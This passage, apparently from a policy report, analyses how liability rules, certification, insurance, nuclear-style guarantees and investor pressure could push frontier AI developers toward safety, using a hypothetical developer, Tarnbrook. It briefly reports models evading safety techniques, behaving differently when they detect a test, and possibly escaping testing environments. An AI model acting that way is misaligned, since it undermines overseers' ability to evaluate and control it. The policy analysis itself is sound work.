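Negligence gives Tarnbrook a somewhat stronger incentive to install the safeguard than strict liability does. If courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, Tarnbrook escapes liability by installing it and saves the full $100 million. That saving is still too small to justify the cost, and it depends on a court finding out that the safeguard was available.

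Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that limited assets are the main reason the largest companies might take too little care. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay a $20 billion claim, which Trout estimates is about the most commercial insurers would ever cover for one company. Smaller developers probably could not pay that much. Trout thinks the race for market share discourages care more, and suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That seems right for harms of this size, but no AI company could pay for a disaster comparable to the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

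Courts could also act before a disaster. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argued against hired verifiers in AI Frontiers, proposes punitive damages for near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified. Trout (2024), an earlier paper, objected that such damages send a very noisy signal and that companies might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

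### Five legal effects a certificate could have

Suppose a verifier has certified Tarn 2. A customer then uses the split-up attack to break into a chain of factories and causes $2 billion of damage. The factories' owner sues Tarnbrook.

Ball's safe harbour would normally bar this claim. It protects a certified developer from liability when other people cause harm by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It does not cover harm from a model that escapes from the developer's own tests, or claims under other laws such as civil rights statutes. Ball would also accept a weaker version that replaces immunity with a presumption of reasonable care above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage.

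The early version of California's SB 813 offered that kind of presumption. Injured people normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of a presumption depends on what it takes to overcome it. An Ohio bill makes the presumption very hard to overcome, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom funded. The factory owner would need clear and convincing evidence that Tarnbrook intentionally did wrong, misled the verifier or hid a risk it discovered later. A grossly negligent developer could therefore keep its protection under Ohio's presumption but lose it under Ball's immunity.

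Connecticut chose a milder effect for its pilot, which starts in July 2027. A certificate will count as evidence in the developer's favour, and the law defines its weight.

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposes using liability rules to encourage companies to have their AI systems certified by a public agency. Companies behind certified systems would have limited liability. If a system was uncertified, the companies behind it would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover full damages from any one of them.

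The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including those that cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Care is no defence under strict liability, so a certificate would not help Tarnbrook. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost onto smaller companies. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so, like California's law, it would miss some of the most capable ones.

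| Effect of the certificate | What the factory owner would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Immunity for customer misuse (Ball) | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| Presumption of due care (early SB 813) | Lack of reasonable care, despite the certificate |
| Supporting evidence (Connecticut) | Lack of reasonable care, with the certificate as evidence for Tarnbrook |
| Limited liability (Scherer) | Negligence; if Tarn 2 were uncertified, only that it caused the damage |
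| None (Future of Life Institute) | Only that Tarn 2 caused the damage |

### What a shield buys and what it costs

Supporters of a liability shield see it as something developers get in return for accepting oversight. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so developers need a reason to let auditors in. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster used a telephone, and victims tend to sue whoever is richest, which will often be the model's developer. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

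Polinsky and Shavell (2010) likewise concluded that the costs of product liability often exceed its benefits. But their conclusion was about widely sold products for which market forces and regulation are already strong. Neither is yet a strong check on the risk that a frontier model poses to third parties.

The main reply is that a shield removes the incentive to exceed the standard. Weil argues in AI Frontiers that it gives companies a reason to do whatever earns the certificate, in place of a broader reason to reduce risk. Suppose Tarnbrook could remove a 2% chance of another $2 billion disaster by spending $5 million to look for attacks that the verifier's standard leaves out. If it were liable, it would spend the money to avoid an expected loss of $40 million, but if it were immune, looking would save it nothing. Ball's exception for recklessness might apply to a company that found the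 attack and ignored it, but probably not to one that never looked.

Shavell's combination was meant to solve this problem, which arises because no verifier can foresee every risk. Ordinary negligence has a milder form of it, since a company that has clearly met the standard of care gains little by doing more. Only strict liability gives a company reason to take every worthwhile precaution, up to the limit of the damages it can pay.

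Under American law, federal approval of a product blocks some lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's suit under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The statutes for devices and drugs differ, so courts will probably look first at what a legislature has written about AI certificates.

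A liability shield can attract companies only if they fear being sued without it. Scherer's plan creates that fear by making uncertified developers strictly liable, whereas Ball relies on the uncertainty of existing law. Where the examination is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois, the state does not need to offer a shield to get developers to take part. Connecticut's approach then looks best, because it rewards honest effort but still lets a court ask what else the developer should have done. Full immunity is hard to justify for catastrophic risks, since the developer already stands to lose too little.

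### Could insurers replace hired verifiers?

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever checked Tarn 2 would have to pay for missing the split-up attack. The government would set minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but would not need to judge the models itself.

Insurers in other industries have reduced risk as well as paid for losses. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest tests of a new hazard. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

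An AI insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, or pay a verifier to do the work. It would assess what Tarnbrook's models can do, how well its safeguards resist attack and who uses its products, then charge extra for whatever remained unclear. The policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run or a decision to release weights would trigger another review. The insurer could also refuse to renew the policy until Tarnbrook fixed a fault.

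Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout a year. Tarnbrook would then pay between $18 million and $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. If fixing its vulnerability to the split-up attack lowered its rate from 10% to 6%, Tarnbrook would save $12 million a year.

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers pay part of each loss and by inspecting them, but they do not always try hard. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, imposed shallow security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the attackers. CSIS accepts this criticism and attributes these failures to insurers'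 inability to see how well their customers protected themselves.

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, opposes a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits, arguing that insurers would cover small product failures and exclude catastrophes. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophic risks. They could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would still bear the risk. Few insurers would offer that much coverage, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could compel existing insurers to cover them jointly.

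A single insurer for the whole industry would benefit from safety research that helps every developer. It would also have more power over Tarnbrook, which couldn't switch to another insurer. But it could become complacent. Trout concedes that under negligence law such an insurer might prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts would then expect less of its customers. This is another argument for strict liability.

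Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs if the law doesn't hold them liable. If Ball's immunity protected Tarnbrook from claims over customer misuse, its insurer would have little to pay and little reason to test for misuse. A legislature that wants insurers to check developers should not give certified developers full immunity.

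### Why insurers have been excluding AI

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state officials had approved over 80% of these requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose coverage merely because the complaint mentioned AI. Not every insurer that wins approval will use the exclusions; AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to.

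AI is hard to insure partly because many claims could arrive together. Insurers normally rely on accidents being separate, such as a fire in a single warehouse, but a fault in Tarn 2 could harm every business that uses it on the same day. Past losses are also a poor guide to price, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. And insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses, or for what.

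Verification helps most with this last problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, already insures AI agents for up to $50 million if they pass its own certification and quarterly outside tests. But certification does not reduce the risk that many certified businesses will fail at the same time.

Insurers' retreat from AI risk may be temporary. CSIS cites two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think the fears are exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market is forming, as it did for cyberattacks. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and frontier developers need far more cover than insurers offer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in late 2025, which would pay at most 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

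The recruitment firm's position is different because insurance against employment claims still generally covers discrimination by AI hiring tools. Without that cover, the firm might have to pay almost everything itself, because developers limit their liability to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Tarnbrook used the same terms and the firm paid it $200,000 a year, the uninsured firm would have to pay at least $2.8 million of a $3 million award to rejected applicants.

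### Would a guarantee like Price-Anderson help?

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full risk of nuclear power. Today each operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, whoever caused it, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that total, although, as Kierans and colleagues note, the harm could be greater. Congress has promised to consider further help, but has not promised an amount.

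CSIS suggests a similar arrangement for AI. It cites an industry report that outlined a first layer of coverage of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the federal government as a backstop to both. The effect on Tarnbrook would depend on whether the fund replaced Tarnbrook's own liability or came on top of it.

Suppose the fund is $20 billion and the harm is again $50 billion. In the capped version, five developers each pay $4 billion and owe nothing else. In the other version, Tarnbrook first pays everything it has, and its four rivals then together pay up to $20 billion.

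| Who bears the $50 billion | No guarantee | Capped liability | Fund on top of Tarnbrook's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Tarnbrook | $10 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Four rivals | $0 | $16 billion | $20 billion |
| Taxpayers or victims | $40 billion | $29.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| What halving a 1% risk saves Tarnbrook | $50 million | $20 million | $50 million |

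Capping liability would help the victims but make Tarnbrook less careful, since its possible loss falls from $10 billion to $4 billion. Putting the fund on top avoids this and gives the rivals a reason to watch Tarnbrook. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes a version without a fixed limit, in which rivals would cover everything the responsible company could not, and the riskier rivals would pay more. Friedman hopes they would then share safety tools and press each other to use them. But Oxmere cannot easily inspect a competitor's secrets, and a careful company might go bankrupt because of a careless one.

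The nuclear model also fits AI imperfectly. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one regulator, so an accident would be obvious. A faulty AI system could cause thousands of separate losses, and lawyers could argue for years about whether they were one event. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years fighting over whether a 2017 cyberattack that cost the company about $1.4 billion counted as an act of war. Congress would have to define the triggering event in advance and name an official to declare it.

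A free government guarantee would be a subsidy, and the riskiest developers would benefit most. Trout has proposed charging developers a premium that reflects their risk and spending some of the money on safety. Private investors could provide another layer of coverage through catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance, earn interest in normal years and lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests making these bonds compulsory for frontier developers. CSIS proposes preparing the federal layer now but activating it only after officials have collected better data on AI losses.

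A layered guarantee is worth having if the developer's own money stays at risk and the government charges for the public layer. It would pay victims faster and give more companies a reason to prevent a disaster. But in the example, even the better version leaves $19.5 billion that no private party would pay, so developers and insurers would still spend too little on prevention. AI developers would also need a regulator that can step in before an accident, as nuclear regulators can by closing an unsafe reactor.

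## What can investors do, and what do they need from public oversight?

Shareholders would lose money in an AI disaster, though probably far less than everyone else. They also supply the money that lets frontier developers race. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this offering and a private sale to business partners together raised about $117 billion after costs. The buyers got almost no say in how Anthropic uses the money.

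### What investors owe

Ordinary shareholders have few legal duties. If Tarn 2 causes $50 billion of harm, Tarnbrook's shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but the victims cannot normally sue them for more. People who invest on behalf of others have stricter duties. A pension trustee must act loyally and prudently, but owes these duties to the fund's members, not to other people Tarn 2 might hurt.

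Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, argues in Institutional Investor that a trustee's duty of prudence already covers frontier AI safety. Trustees always check a bond issuer's credit, but they usually have no equivalent check for a company whose model might break out of its testing environment. In his view, a trustee must look into a risk that is foreseeable and material, even if nobody knows how likely it is. He thinks failing to ask could even be a breach of duty, though this is an argument about how the law should develop and is not yet a settled rule.

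Ethical standards go further. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a business linked to harm through its business relationships should use its leverage to reduce that harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applies the same idea to investors with small stakes. Neither standard is legally binding.

Directors' duties limit what even a sympathetic board can do. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) explains that in July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary companies must act with "the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and xAI was one until 2024.

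That balance is hard to enforce from outside. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, so a factory owner harmed by a cyberattack cannot. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. About 24,000 Anthropic shares would have met that threshold at the offer price.

### When an investor owns the victims too

A large pension fund typically owns a small piece of almost every listed company. If one company damages the others, the fund loses money on its other holdings. Some scholars call such a fund a "universal owner" and argue that it should restrain a reckless company out of self-interest.

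The safeguard that Tarnbrook rejected earlier would have cost $200 million a year and halved a 1% risk of $50 billion in harm, but Tarnbrook had only $10 billion to lose. Suppose a fund owns 1% of Tarnbrook and 1% of every other listed company. Its share of the cost would be $2 million a year. In a disaster, it would lose 1% of the $10 billion that Tarnbrook pays out, plus 1% of any losses the other companies cannot recover.

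If all the harm falls on listed companies, the safeguard saves the fund an average of $2.5 million a year, so the fund wants Tarnbrook to install it. If half the harm falls on households, hospitals and governments, the fund saves only $1.5 million and, like Tarnbrook's management, does not want the safeguard installed. Broad ownership therefore brings an investor's interests closer to the public's, but the value of a portfolio does not measure harm to people's lives.

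A common owner also has a reason to slow a race between companies. In the earlier example of Tarnbrook and Oxmere, the two companies together earned 12 if both repaired their models, 10 if only one did and 8 if neither did. Someone who owned equal stakes in both would want both to wait and make the repairs, even if they didn't care about outsiders.

Investors who want to slow AI development face two legal obstacles. First, directors do not have to run a company for the benefit of its shareholders' other holdings. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that they should, and the Court of Chancery dismissed his claim in 2024. Second, asking competitors to slow down together may break antitrust law. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that the three fund managers had used their stakes in rival coal companies to cut production. A federal judge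 let most of the case go ahead in 2025, which gives fund managers reason to hesitate before asking several AI developers to delay their models.

### Who controls the developers

| Company | Who has control | What outside investors have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a trust chooses most directors | Ordinary shares, which together carry 49.9%, or partner shares with no general vote |
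| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints every director | Most of the equity, but no power to appoint the board |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 53% of votes | A minority of votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | A minority of votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with about 79% of SpaceX's votes before it went public | A minority of votes |

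Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. The founders' 50.1% comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

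The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the seven directors. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust can appoint or remove one of those four only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust might therefore be unable to replace a majority of the board in a dispute with the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

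The board's power over releases is also unclear. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes law professor Kevin Frazier, who could not find any explicit requirement in the prospectus that Anthropic's board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI has a clearer check on releases, at least on paper. Its foundation owns 26% of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and in ordinary cases the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough.

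None of these structures gives outside investors control. That protects Anthropic and OpenAI from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also prevents shareholders who want more caution from imposing it. Meta, Google and SpaceX have no independent trust or foundation to exercise control instead.

### Before the money goes in

Investors have the most influence while a company still needs their money. A fund considering an investment in Tarnbrook could ask who outside the company can confirm that the safeguards work, who has authority to halt a release, and whether anyone has used that authority. Calvello also recommends questions like these for private funds, whose investors depend on what the managers choose to tell them. Almost nobody is asking those managers about safety.

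The fund can write the answers into the terms of the investment. It might pay Tarnbrook $1 billion now and another $1 billion once a verifier confirms that the filter covers every user, including contractors. AI companies already accept staged payments for commercial reasons. According to Zinner, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. No technical obstacle prevents investors from replacing a delivery milestone with a safety milestone.

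The obstacle is competition among investors. If Tarnbrook has ten offers, it can take one without conditions. Some investors also have a strong interest in speed because they are suppliers, and a pause would reduce their sales. Of the seven companies that bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, five sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

A board seat would give an investor early information and a vote on major decisions, but frontier developers rarely offer one with real power. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can use those shares to elect a director. This is partly because competition law restricts rivals from sharing directors. Microsoft took a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

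OpenAI's board crisis is the best-known case of investors influencing a frontier developer. The board dismissed Sam Altman, then agreed four days later to his return after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. A commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs*, a 2024 forum post, concluded that this kind of informal power deserves more attention than formal rights. The episode shows that pressure from employees and investors can overturn a decision that a board had the legal power to make. It does not show what investors would do about a dangerous model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

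### Votes on AI

Shareholders of a listed company can put requests to the company to a vote, but the result is usually not binding. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

Founders' votes lower these figures. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates the results without the special shares that carry ten votes each. It assumes that everyone holding those shares voted as the board recommended.

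| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: oversight of data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: risks of AI-generated misinformation | No vote | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | No vote | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: oversight of data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | No estimate |
| Amazon: effect of AI data centres on climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | No such shares |

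So even without founder control, all three proposals at Alphabet would have failed. But none of the proposals in the table is about catastrophic risk. A shareholder who worries about cyberattacks may see no use in a report on training data, so these votes are weak evidence of how investors regard frontier safety. They are better evidence about founder control. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got 31% of the official vote, and an estimated 96% when the ten-vote shares are excluded.

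Advisers may also influence how investors vote. Across a broad index of American companies, proposals on social matters averaged 34% support in 2026 when the advisory firm ISS backed them and 10% when it did not, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). This doesn't show that ISS's backing caused the higher support, because ISS may simply back better proposals.

Investors are also finding it harder to get their proposals to a vote. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, count 334 votes on shareholder proposals in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier. The SEC used to review companies' reasons for leaving a proposal off the ballot. In 2025 it agreed with Amazon on only five of the twelve proposals the company wanted to exclude. In 2026 it largely stopped these reviews, and none of the seven proposals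 that Amazon wanted to exclude went to a vote. One of the seven was about responsible AI, according to Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*. An investor group campaigned unsuccessfully against the directors responsible.

In September the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals. State law and each company's own documents would then govern such proposals, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). Texas already lets companies restrict who can submit proposals or sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

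Shareholder votes can do much more at companies that founders don't control. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. At Meta, persuading other shareholders would not be enough without Zuckerberg's agreement.

### What the large funds do

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which makes it close to a universal owner. In 2023 it published a policy stating that it expects boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it and manage the risks. The next year it backed a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI, and the proposal won 37.5% of the vote. Apple has only one class of voting share, so that result is a fairer measure of shareholder opinion than the votes at Alphabet.

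The fund can also sell shares on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended most such exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies, which make up a large part of its value. A fund that tracks the whole market cannot easily threaten to sell its largest holdings.

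The largest American asset managers have become more reluctant to vote for this kind of proposal. In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies, while BlackRock supported about 4% worldwide.

### Talking, selling and suing

Investors mostly engage with companies in private. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examined 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. Share prices rose unusually fast after successful attempts but not after failed ones. Companies that cared about their reputation were more likely to agree.

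This is moderately encouraging, but the investor chose its targets and probably favoured companies it could persuade. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023), by Davidson Heath and colleagues, found that socially responsible funds picked companies that already behaved better and did little to improve them. Neither study covers a request as expensive as delaying a frontier model. Engagement will probably work best on cheap and specific requests, such as publishing an audit summary.

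Selling shares is even less effective. When a fund sells its Tarnbrook shares to another investor, Tarnbrook loses no money, and the new owner may care less about safety. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling shares on ethical grounds has affected companies' cost of capital too little to change their decisions. Refusing to buy newly issued shares withholds money directly, but demand for Anthropic's new shares was strong enough that the underwriters used their full option to buy extra shares, according to Anthropic (2026).

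Shareholders can also sue. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of failing to monitor aircraft safety. The Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Such suits are hard to win because shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, for instance by making no real attempt to oversee a central risk. A board that receives regular reports on Tarn 2's safety but reacts slowly would probably escape liability.

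A second kind of suit concerns false or misleading statements. In 2023, a federal appeals court held in a case against Facebook that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If Tarnbrook's prospectus warned that users "could" evade its safeguards when management already knew about the split-up attack, shareholders could rely on that reasoning. Any damages would compensate them for the fall in the share price, and none would go to the people the attack had hurt.

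### What Anthropic had to tell its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its material risks. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. Anyone who bought shares under a materially false prospectus can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive.

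The SEC enforces these rules but does not vouch for a prospectus's contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Gadinis notes that the company also admitted that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every use. SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, presented Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility.

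Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic had been in its prospectus. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both views are defensible, because a company can name an extreme risk in a prospectus without saying how likely it is.

The disclosure that the law requires also covers the wrong losses, since harm beyond what a company can pay hardly matters to its shareholders. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second document about the risks to the public. The safety frameworks and reports that California requires partly serve this purpose, although nobody has to check them.

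On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

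An investor could not decide whether the critics were right from the number of signatures. The charge about racing is partly a judgement about strategy, and Anthropic had openly announced the change in February. METR's October review was more useful because its staff had read unpublished evidence and could say which of Anthropic's arguments were weak. Investors did not appear alarmed, as the shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on their second day. But a share price reflects what buyers expect to earn, so it does not show that the critics were wrong about the danger to others.

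### What an audit would add

Calvello points out that investors have no equivalent of an audited financial statement for a model's behaviour under stress. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious hidden weakness, and a good verifier flags 14 of them along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. An investor who knew only that a developer had passed would put the chance of a weakness at 6 in 78, or about 8%, compared with 20% without the verifier. If the developer had failed, the chance would be 14 in 22, or about 64%.

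Now suppose the verifier is lenient and flags only four of the weak developers and none of the sound ones. Of the 96 developers that pass, 16 are weak, or about 17%, which is hardly better than with no audit. The lenient verifier's certificate could look identical to a stricter one's, so investors need someone to measure how often verifiers miss faults. A public agency that plants flaws and repeats examinations is better placed to do this than any single fund.

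Investors also need results they can compare and lawfully use. American rules generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else, so Anthropic could not simply hand a damaging audit to its largest shareholders and ask for their advice. A law requiring a public summary would give small shareholders the same facts, and penalties for false statements would make those facts more reliable.

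Even a good certificate can make investors careless. Before 2008, many relied on credit ratings instead of examining mortgage securities themselves, partly because regulations and fund rules referred to the ratings. The same could happen if pension funds' rules allowed them to invest in any certified AI company. Tarnbrook's certificate might cover Tarn 2 while most of the company's value depended on Tarn 3. And if every fund relied on Pellworth, they would all discover any mistake it made at the same time. A fund should treat a certificate as a reason to ask narrower questions, starting with what the verifier could not examine.

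### Investors against regulation

Some investors would prefer less oversight. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

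Andreessen Horowitz argues that heavy or conflicting rules would crush start-ups and help large companies. But the state frontier laws place their main duties only on large developers, including OpenAI and xAI, in which the firm had invested.

A venture fund makes most of its money from a few companies that grow enormously, and it can lose no more than it invested, so it gains from risks that a universal owner would rather avoid. Norway's fund supported comprehensive regulation of AI in its 2023 policy. A binding rule would restrain both Tarnbrook and Oxmere, so a fund like Norway's would not have to organise an agreement between competitors that antitrust law might forbid.
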